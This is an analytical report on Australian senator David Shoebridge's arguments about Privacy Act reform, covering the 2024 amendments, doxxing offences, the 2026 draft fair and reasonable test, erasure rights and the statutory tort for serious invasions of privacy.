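# David Shoebridge on privacy law reform, digital rights and automated decision-making

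## Shoebridge's role and the 2024 privacy amendments

David Shoebridge is an Australian senator who has led the Australian Greens since 30 September 2026. As the party's digital rights spokesperson, a role he took on in June 2022, he argued that the Privacy Act 1988 had fallen well behind the trade in people's data. The Act is the federal law on how government agencies and many businesses handle personal information. He set out much of his case in November 2024, when Parliament was considering the first amendments from a long review of the Act. He did so in additional comments, a statement that a senator attaches to a committee report to add to its findings or differ from them.

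Shoebridge came to the subject as a lawyer, having joined the New South Wales Bar in 2003 and practised mostly in employment, discrimination and tort law (the law of civil wrongs for which one person can sue another). He then spent more than eleven years in the state's upper house before his Senate term began on 1 July 2022. He sat on the Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee, which examined the 2024 bill, so he could put his objections directly to the officials responsible for it.

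The Australian Greens named Shoebridge's brief "Digital Rights & AI" and made him their first dedicated spokesperson on artificial intelligence in a statement of 7 September, *Greens welcome Vanessa Bleyer to federal team, announce portfolios to defend nature* (2026). Three weeks later Larissa Waters stepped down as leader because of ill health, and the party chose him to replace her. It is unclear whether he has kept the brief as leader. Either way, his view of privacy bills now carries more weight because, according to Michael West Media's *Greens reveal new leader after former head steps down* (2026), the Greens hold the balance of power in the Senate.

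### The Privacy Act and its gaps

The Privacy Act applies to "regulated entities", meaning federal agencies and the businesses it covers. Its core rules, the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), cover the collection, use, disclosure and security of personal information. For example, a regulated entity must publish a privacy policy, secure the information it holds, and destroy or de-identify what it no longer needs. Before it sends someone's information overseas, it must take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient will not breach the principles.

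A person whose information a company mishandles cannot sue merely because the company breached the Act. *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Griffiths and McGovern 2024), explains that the person can complain to the regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which may investigate. If the Commissioner finds the complaint justified, the Commissioner can declare what the company must do. Before the 2024 amendments, the Act's main civil penalty applied only to serious or repeated interferences with privacy, so the regulator had few ways to punish an ordinary breach.

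Two exemptions matter most in the reform debate. Many small businesses do not have to follow the Act at all, and an employer's records about its own staff can fall outside it. Industry groups disagree about the small business exemption. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry and the main small business council wanted to keep it, while the Australian Information Industry Association wanted businesses of every size to be accountable for the data they hold. Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, also wanted the Act to cover small businesses. In his additional comments for the Australian Greens, Shoebridge listed the removal of both exemptions, and of a third for political parties, among reforms the government should not lose. He was passing on a submission from the advocacy group Electronic Frontiers Australia. The consumer group CHOICE supported it, and singled out real estate agents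 as small businesses whose handling of data carries high risk.

### From 116 proposals to one bill

The push for reform began in 2019, when the competition regulator recommended changes to the Privacy Act in a report on digital platforms. The government started a review in October 2020 and published the resulting report, which contained 116 proposals, on 16 February 2023. In its response of 28 September 2023, the government agreed to 38 proposals, agreed in principle to 68 with the details still open, and noted the other 10.

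The bill that followed, on 12 September 2024, was what the government called a first tranche. Its main contents were:

- a Children's Online Privacy Code, which the Commissioner had to develop within 24 months, for social media and other online services that children are likely to use;
- a new civil penalty for interferences with privacy that fall short of "serious", with a maximum of $3.3 million for a company at 2024 values, and smaller infringement notices for specific lapses such as a deficient privacy policy;
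- wider powers for the Commissioner to search premises, seize evidence and hold public inquiries;
- new rules on sharing information after emergencies and data breaches, and on sending it to countries with comparable privacy laws;
- a duty on regulated entities to disclose in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions;
- a statutory tort, that is, a right to sue for a serious invasion of privacy;
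- two criminal offences for doxxing, the publication of someone's personal details in a menacing or harassing way.

The government did not change the small business and employee records exemptions. It also left out a new definition of personal information, stricter consent rules, and the proposed test that any handling of personal information be fair and reasonable.

Shoebridge's criticism focused mainly on those omissions. In September 2024, according to Griffiths and McGovern's second-hand account, he called the bill an "extraordinarily unambitious proposal", though the Greens welcomed the children's code and raised the question of the OAIC's funding. By November he had listed four failings: the missing reforms to the definition, the fairness test and consent, and the government's failure to publish a roadmap for the remaining reforms.

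Shoebridge also wanted the Act's objects clause to recognise privacy as a fundamental human right, with a Human Rights Act to codify it later. The first request was the more modest, because an objects clause guides how courts read the rest of a statute but does not by itself give anyone a legal claim. He and the government barely differed on the principle. Mark Dreyfus (2024), in *Privacy And Other Legislation Amendment Bill*, the speech with which he introduced the bill as Attorney-General, called privacy "a fundamental human right". But the bill's new objects clause recognised only a public interest in protecting privacy.

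### The exchange with Ms Fitch

Shoebridge based his explanation for the omissions on one exchange with a departmental official, Ms Fitch, presumably at the committee's public hearing in Canberra on 22 October 2024. Asked why the government had not put at least the wider definition of personal information into the bill, she said the first tranche was "largely things that don't directly and significantly impact on regulated entities", and gave the Commissioner's new powers and the emergency declarations as examples.

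Shoebridge called this an extraordinary proposition and restated it: "you don't want anything to impact on regulated entities". He asked whether the government's ambition had been to change nothing. Fitch replied, "No, not at all," and said that the government intended another tranche and that some of the proposals needed more consultation on their detail. Shoebridge then put his version to her again.

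Shoebridge's version dropped Fitch's three qualifiers. Her "largely" allowed for exceptions, and her "directly and significantly" allowed for indirect or small effects. His version is wrong as a description of the bill. A new penalty of up to $3.3 million for a non-serious breach affects the companies that face it, and a children's code affects the social media services that must comply with it. The statutory tort exposes businesses to lawsuits they did not face before.

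His argument does not need the stronger version, though. The missing reforms are the ones that would have changed what a company may do with data from day to day, and Fitch, in her exact words, came close to conceding that the government had held such changes back. Consistent with this, several business groups welcomed the bill because it added no burden by way of the exemptions. In his conclusion, Shoebridge restored one qualifier and blamed the "serious missed opportunity" on a decision not to "significantly impact on regulated entities". This wording fits the evidence better but makes the charge milder. It no longer implies that the government acted in bad faith by wanting no change at all. The government may only have been slow, doing the easier things first, and how much that delay matters depends on when the harder reforms arrive.

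### The timetable and the case for stages

This is why the roadmap came first on his list. He wrote that almost every submission had remarked on the uncertainty businesses and the public faced about the government's overall plan. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted a date for each proposal the government had agreed to, in full or in principle. Digital Rights Watch, an advocacy group that thought the bill was a good first step, asked for a time frame for the hundred or more reforms still to come.

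Shoebridge reported a strong consensus that the government should publish the roadmap with the bill and table the comprehensive laws "not less than six months after the next election". He presumably meant no more than six months, since the same sentence includes a call for the laws as soon as possible.

Dreyfus argued for proceeding in stages because the government had to weigh stronger protections against their other effects, and careful consultation would produce the fairest outcome. His department would develop the next tranche "over the coming months", with draft provisions for targeted consultation. The argument has some merit, because new enforcement powers do not depend on settling what counts as personal information, and waiting for a single bill would have delayed the children's code and the right to sue.

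The first tranche included the statutory tort, although the government had accepted it only in principle and had promised to consult media organisations further about it. Agreement in principle therefore did not by itself keep a proposal out of the bill. The government could answer that the Australian Law Reform Commission had designed the tort in 2014. Shoebridge's reply is that designs for the other reforms also exist, in European law for instance, and that many businesses in Australia already comply with them.

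Later events have supported Shoebridge more than Dreyfus on this point. Australians voted in May 2025, so a six-month limit would have expired that November. The government released the second tranche on 31 August 2026, nearly two years after Dreyfus's speech, and only as a draft bill for public comment.

### The doxxing offences

Shoebridge's position on doxxing changed during the inquiry. The offences were a response to pro-Palestinian activists publishing the details of almost 600 Jewish writers, artists and academics from a WhatsApp group. The government began a public consultation on doxxing in March 2024. Dreyfus also presented the offences as a response to domestic violence, where abusers use the same tactic against women.

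The first offence applies to a person who uses a phone or internet service to distribute someone's personal data in a way that reasonable people would regard, in all the circumstances, as menacing or harassing. The maximum sentence is six years in prison. The second offence has a maximum of seven years and applies to a person who targets members of a group wholly or partly because of a belief about the group's race, religion, sex, disability or another protected attribute. "Personal data" means information that enables others to identify, contact or locate someone, such as a name, a photograph or an email address.

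Griffiths and McGovern report that the Greens broadly supported the offences in September 2024, but do not quote Shoebridge on the point. Two months later he agreed with Digital Rights Watch and the Queensland Council for Civil Liberties that the government should take the offence out of the bill and pursue it as separate legislation. He objected that the offence as drafted did not require intention, could catch someone who shared a politician's publicly available email address with a few people, and had no exemption for industrial disputes or other political purposes.

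The email example is weaker than it sounds because, although an email address counts as personal data, sharing one is a crime only if done in a menacing or harassing way. Dreyfus relied on that threshold to protect legitimate publication. The worry about disputes is harder to dismiss. If a union posted a manager's name and workplace during a strike and urged its members to make themselves heard, it would have no exemption to invoke and would have to hope that a court did not find the post harassing. The concern was not confined to the left. Senator Paul Scarr, the Liberal deputy chair of the committee, wanted the government to amend the offence because it might be too wide. During the March consultation, the constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey had urged care to avoid infringing the implied constitutional freedom of political communication.

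Shoebridge's November position was still compatible with making doxxing a crime, because he had withdrawn support only for this draft in this bill. The offences stayed in, but the Senate added an independent review 24 months after their introduction, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2024) noted. The review is therefore due in December 2026.

### How the bill passed

The House of Representatives passed the bill on 6 November 2024, eight days before the Senate committee reported. The committee recommended that the Senate pass it with mostly minor changes. According to InnovationAus' *Coalition demands split of privacy package*, the conservative Coalition threatened to withhold its Senate votes unless the government split the package. Without those votes, the government would have depended on the crossbench. Scarr wanted to remove the statutory tort and Shoebridge wanted to remove the doxxing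 offences, but both stayed in the bill.

The Senate passed the bill in a late sitting on 28 November, the House accepted the Senate's changes the next day, and the bill became law as the 2024 Act on 10 December. The Parliament of Australia's *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024* (2024), the official page on the bill's progress, lists 35 amendments that the Senate agreed to, all of them the government's. They gave effect to the committee's recommendations, including a consultation period of at least 60 days for the children's code, which Shoebridge had supported. None addressed the four failings he had identified. The page does not break the final vote down by party or list unsuccessful amendments, so it does not show how the Greens voted or what changes they sought on the floor. Shoebridge did not call for the bill's defeat in his comments.

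The government tabled its formal response to the committee's report on 7 May 2026, almost eighteen months after the bill passed. In its notice of that response, *Government Response to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee Report* (2026), the Attorney-General's Department counts the government's replies to the Opposition's twelve additional recommendations but does not mention the Greens' comments. Shoebridge had made his demands in those comments without setting them out as numbered recommendations.

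## Consent, personal information and the fair and reasonable test

Three of the four failings that Shoebridge listed in 2024 belong to one argument. He thought the Privacy Act relied too heavily on consent, protected too narrow a class of information, and lacked a general rule against using that information unfairly. Pieced together from his additional comments for the Australian Greens, the argument runs:

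1. A person can consent under the Act without understanding what they are agreeing to.
2. People cannot realistically read or manage the terms they accept.
3. Companies later use the data in new ways, well after the person agreed.
4. So the law should judge the handling itself, whether or not the person clicked "I agree".

### Where consent falls short

Shoebridge was right about the wording of the Act, which defines consent only as express or implied consent and does not mention understanding. He called this "so simplistic as to be meaningless", which goes a little far. In its guidelines, the regulator already treats consent as valid only if the person is adequately informed, but the guidelines do not bind a court.

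His evidence that people cannot manage their privacy came from the Consumer Policy Research Centre, an Australian consumer think tank. The centre estimated that Australians would need an average of 30 minutes a day to adjust their privacy settings fully instead of accepting the defaults, and 14 hours to read the policies of the sites and apps they use daily. Managing privacy took an average of two minutes per site or app, compared with 3.1 seconds for the centre's participant in Europe. The centre found that 45% of participants struggled to find and adjust the settings.

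Shoebridge quoted these figures without saying how many people took part, how the centre recruited them or which tasks it timed, so the 45% could describe a large group or a handful of people. The European comparison rests on one person. Nobody can read a privacy notice in 3.1 seconds, so the figure presumably measures how quickly that person could refuse. That would suggest that European law makes it easier to refuse, but not that Europeans understand what they accept. Since many settings carry over from one visit to the next, 30 minutes a day is probably an upper limit. The argument does not depend on exact numbers, because hardly anyone would read the policies even if it took four hours instead of 14.

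Shoebridge gave no example in 2024 for his claim about later uses, though training AI models on old posts and photographs would be one. This claim matters most to his conclusion, because even a clear notice cannot tell people about a use that nobody has thought of yet. A government could deal with unread terms by improving consent, with shorter notices and easy ways to refuse. Shoebridge wanted that too, with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as the model.

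A more familiar remedy for unforeseen uses is a purpose limit, under which a company generally needs fresh permission before it uses data for an unrelated purpose. The case for adding a fair and reasonable test is strongest where neither consent nor a purpose limit protects people. A company might state its purpose clearly, and a person might agree because they need the service, yet the practice might still harm them badly with little benefit to anyone but the company.

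### What the test requires

In 2024 Shoebridge described the test loosely, as a duty to handle information in a way that is transparent, reasonable and in line with community expectations. The 2026 draft bill is more exact. Under the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026), a regulated entity must not collect, use or disclose personal information unless doing so is lawful and "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". In deciding whether it is, the entity must consider:

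- whether a reasonable person would expect the handling;
- whether the handling relates to the entity's functions or activities;
- whether the entity is transparent about its means and purposes;
- whether it could achieve its purpose with less information, or with information that is not personal;
- whether the person has a genuine choice;
- the effect on the person's privacy and the risk of harm, including whether these are proportionate to the benefits for the person or the entity;
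- if the person is a child, the child's best interests as a primary consideration.

The Privacy Act review had proposed a similar list in 2023, covering reasonable expectations; the kind, sensitivity and amount of information; necessity for the entity's functions; the risk of unjustified harm; proportionality; the best interests of children; and the objects of the Act. That list had no separate factor for genuine choice.

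No single factor in the draft is decisive. *Privacy Reform* (2026), the Attorney-General's Department consultation paper that accompanied the draft, describes a holistic assessment in which a practice can fall short on some factors and still pass. The standard is objective, so one user's unusual expectations do not count. A company also cannot make a practice reasonably expected just by describing it in a privacy policy. The test does not apply where a law requires or authorises the handling of the information, or in listed situations such as a serious threat to someone's life.

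Consent therefore becomes one way of giving people a choice, and a company that has it can still fail the test. The draft keeps a separate requirement for consent, which generally applies when a regulated entity collects sensitive information, such as health, religion or sexual orientation, and when a business trades personal information. In both cases the consent must be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous. The department thinks pre-ticked boxes and requests that bundle several practices into one agreement would probably not qualify. These requirements largely address Shoebridge's complaint about understanding.

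The draft would replace the Act's existing principles on collection, use and disclosure with the fair and reasonable test. Companies would no longer have an express duty to get consent for an unexpected or unrelated use. Instead, they would have to judge whether the use was fair and reasonable, with the original purpose as an important consideration. This would give companies somewhat less freedom to continue harmful but well-documented practices and somewhat more to use information in harmless but unexpected ways. Companies that assess themselves generously might also gain some freedom. Shoebridge presented the test in 2024 as a straightforward amendment to the Act, which suggests an extra layer of protection, and he did not mention this trade-off in his public response to the draft.

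Under the GDPR, a European company must have one of several legal grounds before it processes personal data, such as the person's consent, a contract with them, or a legitimate interest that their rights do not outweigh. The Australian test does not list grounds like these. A company would have to show that the practice as a whole is fair and reasonable, and the regulator or a court could disagree.

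### From "about" to "relates to"

The test applies only to personal information, so a company doesn't have to meet it for data outside that definition. Shoebridge therefore wanted the definition changed at the same time. In 2024 he wrote that it left out real-time location, browsing histories, IP addresses, device identifiers and the inferences that companies draw from them. That was an overstatement, because some of this information can already qualify when it is about a person whom the company can reasonably identify. But companies can dispute whether it qualifies, partly by arguing that it is not "about" a person.

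The draft would replace "about" with "relates to". The department illustrates the change with the example of a building inspector who reports on storm damage to a commercial property. The inspector's name and contact details relate to the inspector, but the findings relate to the building. If a regulator later uses the report to investigate the inspector for negligence, the findings also relate to the inspector. So information can relate to someone because of what it reveals about them or how an organisation uses it, but a remote or trivial connection is not enough.

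The person must still be identifiable, but the draft makes clear that this does not require a name. It is enough, for example, that a company can single someone out and deal with them as a distinct individual. The draft's examples include identifiers, location data and patterns of activity. Shoebridge said the new wording "closes a loophole companies have exploited for years". It narrows the loophole, but I expect companies to argue less about whether data is about a person and more about whether they could reasonably identify that person.

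The draft also specifies when an inference counts as information a company has collected. In the department's example, a customer's order for a halal meal is not sensitive information merely because someone could guess the customer's religion from it. But if the company later works out the customer's religion to send marketing about a religious festival, it collects sensitive information when it first records or uses that conclusion. Shoebridge welcomed this because a company could previously infer something about a person's health and claim that it had never collected anything.

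### An example: selling a health inference

Suppose a weather app records a user's location every few minutes. The app's company notices weekly visits to a dialysis clinic, marks the user's advertising identifier "likely kidney disease", and sells that label to a marketing firm. The user tapped "I agree" when installing the app, and the company is too large for the small business exemption.

Under the current law, the company's best argument is that its records are about a device, not a person. If that succeeds, the Act does not apply. Otherwise, the label is probably health information, which the company generally needs consent to collect, although it could argue that it generated the label rather than collecting it. Selling the label is a further use, unrelated to the weather, so it would generally need consent too. The company would then point to the user's tap on "I agree", and the regulator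 could answer that the user was not properly informed. The dispute would be about the quality of the consent, and nobody would have to decide whether selling the label was acceptable.

Under the draft, the label is personal information because it relates to someone the company has singled out. The location trail is sensitive information because the draft adds to that category tracking data that locates a person to within 500 metres over time. The company would need valid consent to collect the trail, to collect the health inference and to sell that inference. One tap on a general agreement would almost certainly not cover all three.

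Even if the company properly obtains all three consents, it still has to pass the fair and reasonable test. A reasonable person would not expect a weather app to sell a diagnosis, and the app could forecast the weather with a rough location. The user risks discrimination while the company takes most of the benefit, which the department considers unlikely to be proportionate. The company could argue that selling data is one of its business activities and that the user had a real choice, but it would probably lose. It would have a much better case if it had instead used the label, with the user's consent, to warn them about dangerous heat.

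### Whether the test is new

Shoebridge argued in 2024 that other jurisdictions already used the test and that Western Australia soon would. Rob Nicholls, a researcher at the University of Sydney, called the 2026 version a world first and "unique to Australia" in IDM's *Australia is eyeing a world‑first ‘fair and reasonable’ test for data collection* (2026). The two claims are compatible if they refer to different versions of the test.

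The general idea is not new. The GDPR lists fairness among its principles, and Canada's federal privacy law limits companies to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Western Australia's law covers state public bodies, so it is a precedent for government agencies but not for private companies. Nicholls seems to mean a narrower design, in which one fairness test is central to the law and applies to businesses and agencies even where a person has consented. If so, he may be right, although the Canadian rule comes close. Shoebridge named only Western Australia, but the foreign precedents support his view that legislators can write such a rule. They are less help in predicting how Australian courts would weigh these seven factors.

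### Uncertainty and cost

Nicholls expected business groups to object that the test is uncertain, and the government's launch of the draft gave that objection some support. In *Press conference*, the transcript of the launch, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland suggested that someone who signs up to a streaming service would not expect one of its owners to market a printed financial newspaper to them. A journalist then asked whether Instagram could still show someone McDonald's advertisements because they were near a McDonald's. Rowland replied that it would depend on the circumstances, including how the company had obtained the data. She said businesses had told her they wanted guidance from the regulator.

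Shoebridge's claim that the test would be a simple amendment does not answer this objection, because a rule that is easy to write can still be hard to apply. His point that many businesses already comply with the GDPR does not answer it either, because Europe does not use the test in this form. That point better supports changing the definition of personal information. The better defence of the test is that any list of banned practices would soon be out of date, but adopting the test would mean accepting some years of uncertainty while the regulator and the courts work through cases.

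The cost of the proposed reforms was harder to debate in 2024 because the government would not publish a cost-benefit analysis prepared by the economic consultancy ACIL Allen. InnovationAus reported that Shoebridge pressed for the analysis at the committee's hearings and that the Attorney-General's Department refused to release it, citing cabinet confidentiality. The Liberal senator Scarr also called for its release, arguing that senators should have all the relevant analysis before they voted. Shoebridge was taking a risk, since the figures might have favoured his opponents. Without them, neither side could show whether the harder reforms were worth their cost.

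There was some evidence of public support. In a June 2024 survey of 1,010 households by the consumer group CHOICE (2024), 77% agreed that businesses should use personal information only in ways that are fair to the person. However, few people would object to fairness in the abstract, and the published result does not show how many would accept higher prices or fewer free services in return.

In an August 2025 interim report, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, advised against a right to erasure because it expected compliance to be expensive. Such a right would let people require companies to delete their data. The commission also proposed letting businesses meet their privacy obligations by achieving good outcomes instead of following set procedures.

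Shoebridge replied in the Australian Greens' *Productivity report fails community and culture by listening only to big business* (2025), calling the Commission's position on erasure irresponsible because other countries had shown that such laws were possible and affordable. This is a good answer to the claim that erasure is unworkable, but a weaker one on cost, since a law can exist and still cost more than it is worth. The argument is also stronger for global platforms, which have already built deletion systems for Europe, than for small Australian companies that have not.

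He also accused the Commission of treating people's consent to AI training as "less important than corporate profits". He can hold this view while also believing that digital consent is a fiction, because a clear refusal is good evidence that someone has not agreed, even though a click on "I agree" is poor evidence that they have agreed to much. Under the draft's fair and reasonable test, however, a lack of genuine choice counts against a company but does not decide the outcome. A company could conceivably train a model on someone's non-sensitive information over their objection if the other factors favoured the company.

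### Shoebridge's response to the draft bill

The draft that the government released on 31 August 2026 adopted much of what Shoebridge had asked for in 2024. In the Australian Greens' *Privacy laws welcome progress, but let’s deal with glasses now* (2026), issued the same day, he welcomed the new definition and the treatment of inferences, and his party welcomed the fair and reasonable test. He still called the bill only "a modest step forward". Rountree, Guyot and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise businesses, judged in *A new era for privacy* that it would be the most significant overhaul since the Australian Privacy Principles began in 2014. Law firms have an interest in making new rules sound demanding, but their description seems more accurate on the handling of data. "Modest" better describes the bill's effect on how many organisations and people the Act covers.

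Shoebridge's most specific criticism was that the right to erasure applies only to "large digital platforms". These are online services that averaged at least 2.5 million monthly users in Australia, or whose business group had at least $500 million in revenue, in the previous financial year. He argued that any company able to build systems to capture people's data should have to delete it on request, and that the thresholds leave out "every small app".

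That is slightly overstated. The revenue test counts the worldwide revenue of the whole corporate group, so a small app with a very large owner qualifies. The government could also add smaller platforms by regulation. Other companies would still have to destroy or de-identify information they no longer need, but a user could not make them do so on request. This gap matters because a little-known app can hold more revealing data than a large platform, as the dialysis example suggests. The thresholds spare small companies the expense of handling requests. One compromise would be to extend the right to smaller companies that hold sensitive information or trade in data.

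The right to erasure has limits even on the large platforms, which could keep information that the law requires them to retain, that they strictly need for a service the person still uses, or that they cannot feasibly destroy after taking reasonable steps. When a journalist asked whether the government could impose erasure on AI models, Rowland answered that large platforms already have to comply in the EU and know how to do it. Shoebridge had made much the same argument against the Productivity Commission a year earlier.

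Shoebridge also objected that the government had left the small business and employee records exemptions unchanged. He was right about employee records. The draft keeps the general small business exemption, but it rewrites the rule that applies the Act to some small businesses that trade personal information. Shoebridge also wanted the Act extended to people who wear smart glasses for private purposes.

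The Australian Greens also complained about the short consultation and the 1,000-word limit on submissions. The public had less than three weeks, until 18 September, to comment on roughly 40 proposals, and the limit allowed about 25 words for each. Shoebridge himself wanted the law settled "this year, not this decade". A longer consultation was compatible with that, since a few more weeks would have added little to the "more than a year" that Rowland said the government had already spent on this second tranche.

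At the launch, Rowland hoped to introduce the bill before the end of 2026, expected a parliamentary committee to examine it, and saw no reason it could not become law within a year. It is unclear whether she had introduced it by early December. The draft leaves its commencement dates blank. Until Parliament passes the bill, companies can keep relying on the old definitions of consent and personal information.

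## The right to sue for serious invasions of privacy

Since 10 June 2025, people have been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy under a statutory tort created by the first tranche of reforms. Parliament has yet to pass the second tranche. The tort applies to individuals, small businesses and employers as well as large companies, so it covers many people and firms that the Australian Privacy Principles do not. But it is limited to serious invasions, and the victim has to bring the case.

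### What a plaintiff must prove

Under Parliament of Australia's *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024* (2024), the person suing (the plaintiff) has to establish five things:

1. The defendant either intruded on the plaintiff's seclusion, for example by recording private activities, or misused information about the plaintiff, which includes collecting, using or disclosing it.
2. A person in the plaintiff's position would reasonably have expected privacy. A court can consider the place, the device, the plaintiff's age and conduct, the kind of information and whether it was already public.
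3. The defendant invaded the plaintiff's privacy intentionally or recklessly.
4. The invasion was serious, judged partly by the distress or harm to dignity it was likely to cause an ordinary person.
5. The public interest in the plaintiff's privacy outweighed any competing public interest, such as freedom of expression, open justice or national security.

The plaintiff does not have to prove any damage. Nor does it matter whether misused information was true, which separates the tort from defamation.

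A defendant has a defence if the law authorised the invasion, if the plaintiff consented, or if the defendant reasonably believed it was necessary to prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. A defendant who acted proportionately to protect people or property also has a defence. Publishers can use three defences from defamation law, including fair reporting of public proceedings.

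The consent defence covers implied consent. Parliament told courts to interpret the tort separately from the rest of the Privacy Act, so the stricter definition of consent in the 2026 draft bill presumably would not apply to it. A company could still rely on the kind of consent that Shoebridge called a fiction, although a court might doubt that a general "I agree" covered a serious invasion.

A successful plaintiff can recover damages, including for emotional distress. The court can also order an apology, a correction, the destruction of recordings or the surrender of profits. Damages for non-financial harm, together with any punitive damages, cannot exceed $478,550 or the maximum for non-financial harm in defamation, whichever is higher. An adult normally has to sue within a year of learning of the invasion and within three years of the invasion itself, though a court can extend the limit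 to six years.

### How the tort differs from a complaint

Suppose a receptionist at a private clinic reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity and tells friends what is in it. The neighbour could complain to the regulator that the clinic failed to secure the file, but the regulator could not pursue the receptionist, because the privacy principles do not bind the receptionist.

Under the tort, the neighbour can sue the receptionist. Suing the clinic is harder because the neighbour would have to show that the clinic itself was reckless or was legally responsible for its employee's act. *Additional comments by Deputy Chair Senator Paul Scarr* quotes a complaint from the main small business council that the bill left employers' legal responsibility for their employees' acts unclear.

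A direct right of action would fill this gap by letting the neighbour sue the clinic for breaching the privacy principles, even if the clinic had only been careless. The Privacy Act review proposed this right in 2023, but Parliament has not enacted it. The Australian Institute of Company Directors generally supported the tort but did not want people to be able to claim compensation under both the tort and the direct right for the same invasion, especially in class actions after a cyber-attack. Parliament could meet that objection by drafting a rule against double recovery, without giving up the direct right.

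### Shoebridge's position and the call to remove the tort

In his 2024 comments for the Australian Greens, Shoebridge gave the tort one paragraph. He wrote that there were "valid concerns" about its drafting and how it would work in practice. He wanted the Attorney-General to review the submissions carefully, especially those from legal groups, to ensure that the tort delivered on the Australian Law Reform Commission's "longstanding recommendations". He did not specify the concerns or ask for the tort's removal. He also took no position in the paragraph on negligence, journalists or the police.

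The commission, a federal body that advises on changes to the law, set out its design in a 2014 report on serious invasions of privacy in the digital era. Shoebridge treated that report as the standard, and the final Act only partly follows it. Australia's Right to Know, a coalition of large news organisations, told the committee that the commission had thought it essential to make the public interest part of what a plaintiff must prove, and not merely a defence. Barbara McDonald, the law professor who led the commission's inquiry, conceded that the bill departed from this and said she had "no idea" why. The final Act does include the public interest among the five elements a plaintiff must prove, but Parliament departed from the commission's design on journalism.

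Scarr wanted the Senate to remove the tort from the bill and consult further. People had about three weeks to make submissions, the government had not released a draft beforehand, and there were too many proposed amendments for senators to assess in time. The Australian Medical Association also asked the government to withdraw the tort because it feared that health providers would face more lawsuits and medical research would suffer.

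The long history of proposals for a right to sue weakens Scarr's case for delay. PIAC's *Privacy remedies*, a submission from a Sydney legal centre, records that the New South Wales and Victorian law reform commissions had also recommended one. Judges were also starting to act without Parliament. Forbes, in *Victorian Court Recognises Invasion of Privacy as Actionable Right*, describes a case in which a Victorian court awarded $30,000 in damages. Delay would have left judges to settle the limits of the right case by case. Scarr's argument about the wording was stronger, since the change to the public interest element suggests that scrutiny improved it. Both he and Shoebridge wanted the drafting examined more closely, but only Scarr wanted to delay the tort until that was done.

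### Carelessness and data breaches

The commission limited its tort to intentional and reckless invasions, and Parliament did the same. If a company carelessly leaves a customer database open and a hacker copies it, the customers cannot sue the company under the tort. They could in theory sue the hacker, but the Right to Know coalition pointed out that the culprits in data breaches are likely to be foreign criminals whom nobody will sue. The coalition was opposing the tort, but its point is a good argument for extending it to negligence.

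The case against allowing claims for negligence is that a single mistake can affect millions of people, none of whom would have to prove damage. Such claims could ruin a company over a lapse that harmed hardly anyone. The direct right of action looks like a better remedy against careless companies, because a court could measure their conduct against specific duties to secure data.

The Ai Group, a national employer association, objected even to liability for recklessness, calling it "oppressive" and predicting that employers would become excessively cautious with workers' information. But the Act takes its definition of recklessness from the Criminal Code, under which a person must know of a substantial risk and take it without justification. Running an ordinary payroll falls well short of that standard, although a company that ignored its own engineers' warnings about an exposed database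 might meet it.

### Journalists, police and government agencies

The tort does not apply to professional journalists, or their employers, when they collect, prepare or publish news, current affairs, documentaries or commentary. To qualify, a journalist must be subject to professional standards or a code of practice, but does not lose the exemption by breaching them. QLS Proctor's *A new cause of action for serious invasions of privacy* (2025) reports that the government agreed to exempt the media over the objections of McDonald and another privacy scholar, David Rolph.

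In 2004 the model Naomi Campbell won a privacy claim in Britain against the publisher of the *Daily Mirror*. She accepted that the paper could reveal her drug addiction, because she had publicly denied taking drugs. The judges held, by three to two, that it had gone too far by printing details of her treatment and photographs of her leaving a meeting. In Australia the exemption would probably have defeated the whole claim, without a court having to separate the justified part of the story from the rest.

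Right to Know replied that there was no evidence of systemic intrusion by the Australian media, and that litigation costs threatened journalism that was already struggling. Commercial Radio Australia added that British privacy law had chilled reporting. Cost is the strongest objection, since a publisher can win on public interest grounds and still spend heavily on the case. But the Act already lets a court dismiss hopeless claims early. It is hard to see why a journalist who has broken the profession's own code should keep complete protection.

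The exemption does not clearly protect a journalist's source, which also worried the coalition. A pending case may test this. According to Mooney, Austin and Ferrali, lawyers at Wotton Kearney, the Sydney restaurateur Maurice Terzini is suing Nine Entertainment and his former wife, who he alleges disclosed private information to one of Nine's journalists.

Government agencies are exempt from the tort if they act in good faith in performing, or purporting to perform, their functions, so an agency that honestly but wrongly believes it has a power is exempt. Police forces and intelligence agencies are exempt even without good faith. Their staff are exempt only while performing their duties, so an officer who looked up a former partner for personal reasons could probably still face a claim, but the force could not.

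McDonald (2026) argues in *NSW privacy law and the new tort of serious invasion of privacy* that these exemptions stop the tort from protecting people against excessive or unlawful use of official powers. She seems right, because lawful authority is already a defence, so the exemptions matter most when an agency acted without it. The police could answer that proving an operation lawful might expose it in court, but closed hearings would meet that concern without a blanket exemption.

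### The first cases

The Ai Group also feared that the tort would open "the floodgates to a litigious culture". More than a year after the tort took effect, Leder and Ferrali, also of Wotton Kearney, found that the expected surge in claims had not occurred and that no court had yet decided a claim at trial.

The first published judgment came on 7 October 2025, in *Kurraba Group v Williams*. Kurraba, a Sydney property developer with plans to rebuild a site in Alexandria, sued together with its chief executive, Nicholas Smith (Sakaris, Jones and Lane, *Putting the privacy tort to the test*, 2025). According to Thomson Geer's *Privacy law in action* (2025), the case involved an alleged "campaign of extortion" and the publication of wedding photos online. Judge Judith Gibson of the New South Wales District Court granted an urgent temporary injunction.

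Leder, Austin and colleagues report that the judge treated the photos as private because people intend such pictures to be "as private as possible", and because Smith and his wife were not public figures and had not meant to publish them. She only had to find a serious question to be tried, which is a much lower bar than proof. The judgment shows that the tort can quickly stop someone from spreading private material, but it does not settle what counts as a serious invasion of privacy or how much a victim can recover.

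In the next prominent case, Brittany Groth, the wife of a Victorian politician, sued over *Herald Sun* articles about when the couple's relationship began. The newspaper asked the Federal Court for an early ruling on the journalism exemption, but the parties settled in November 2025 before the court decided the question. The paper apologised and removed the articles.

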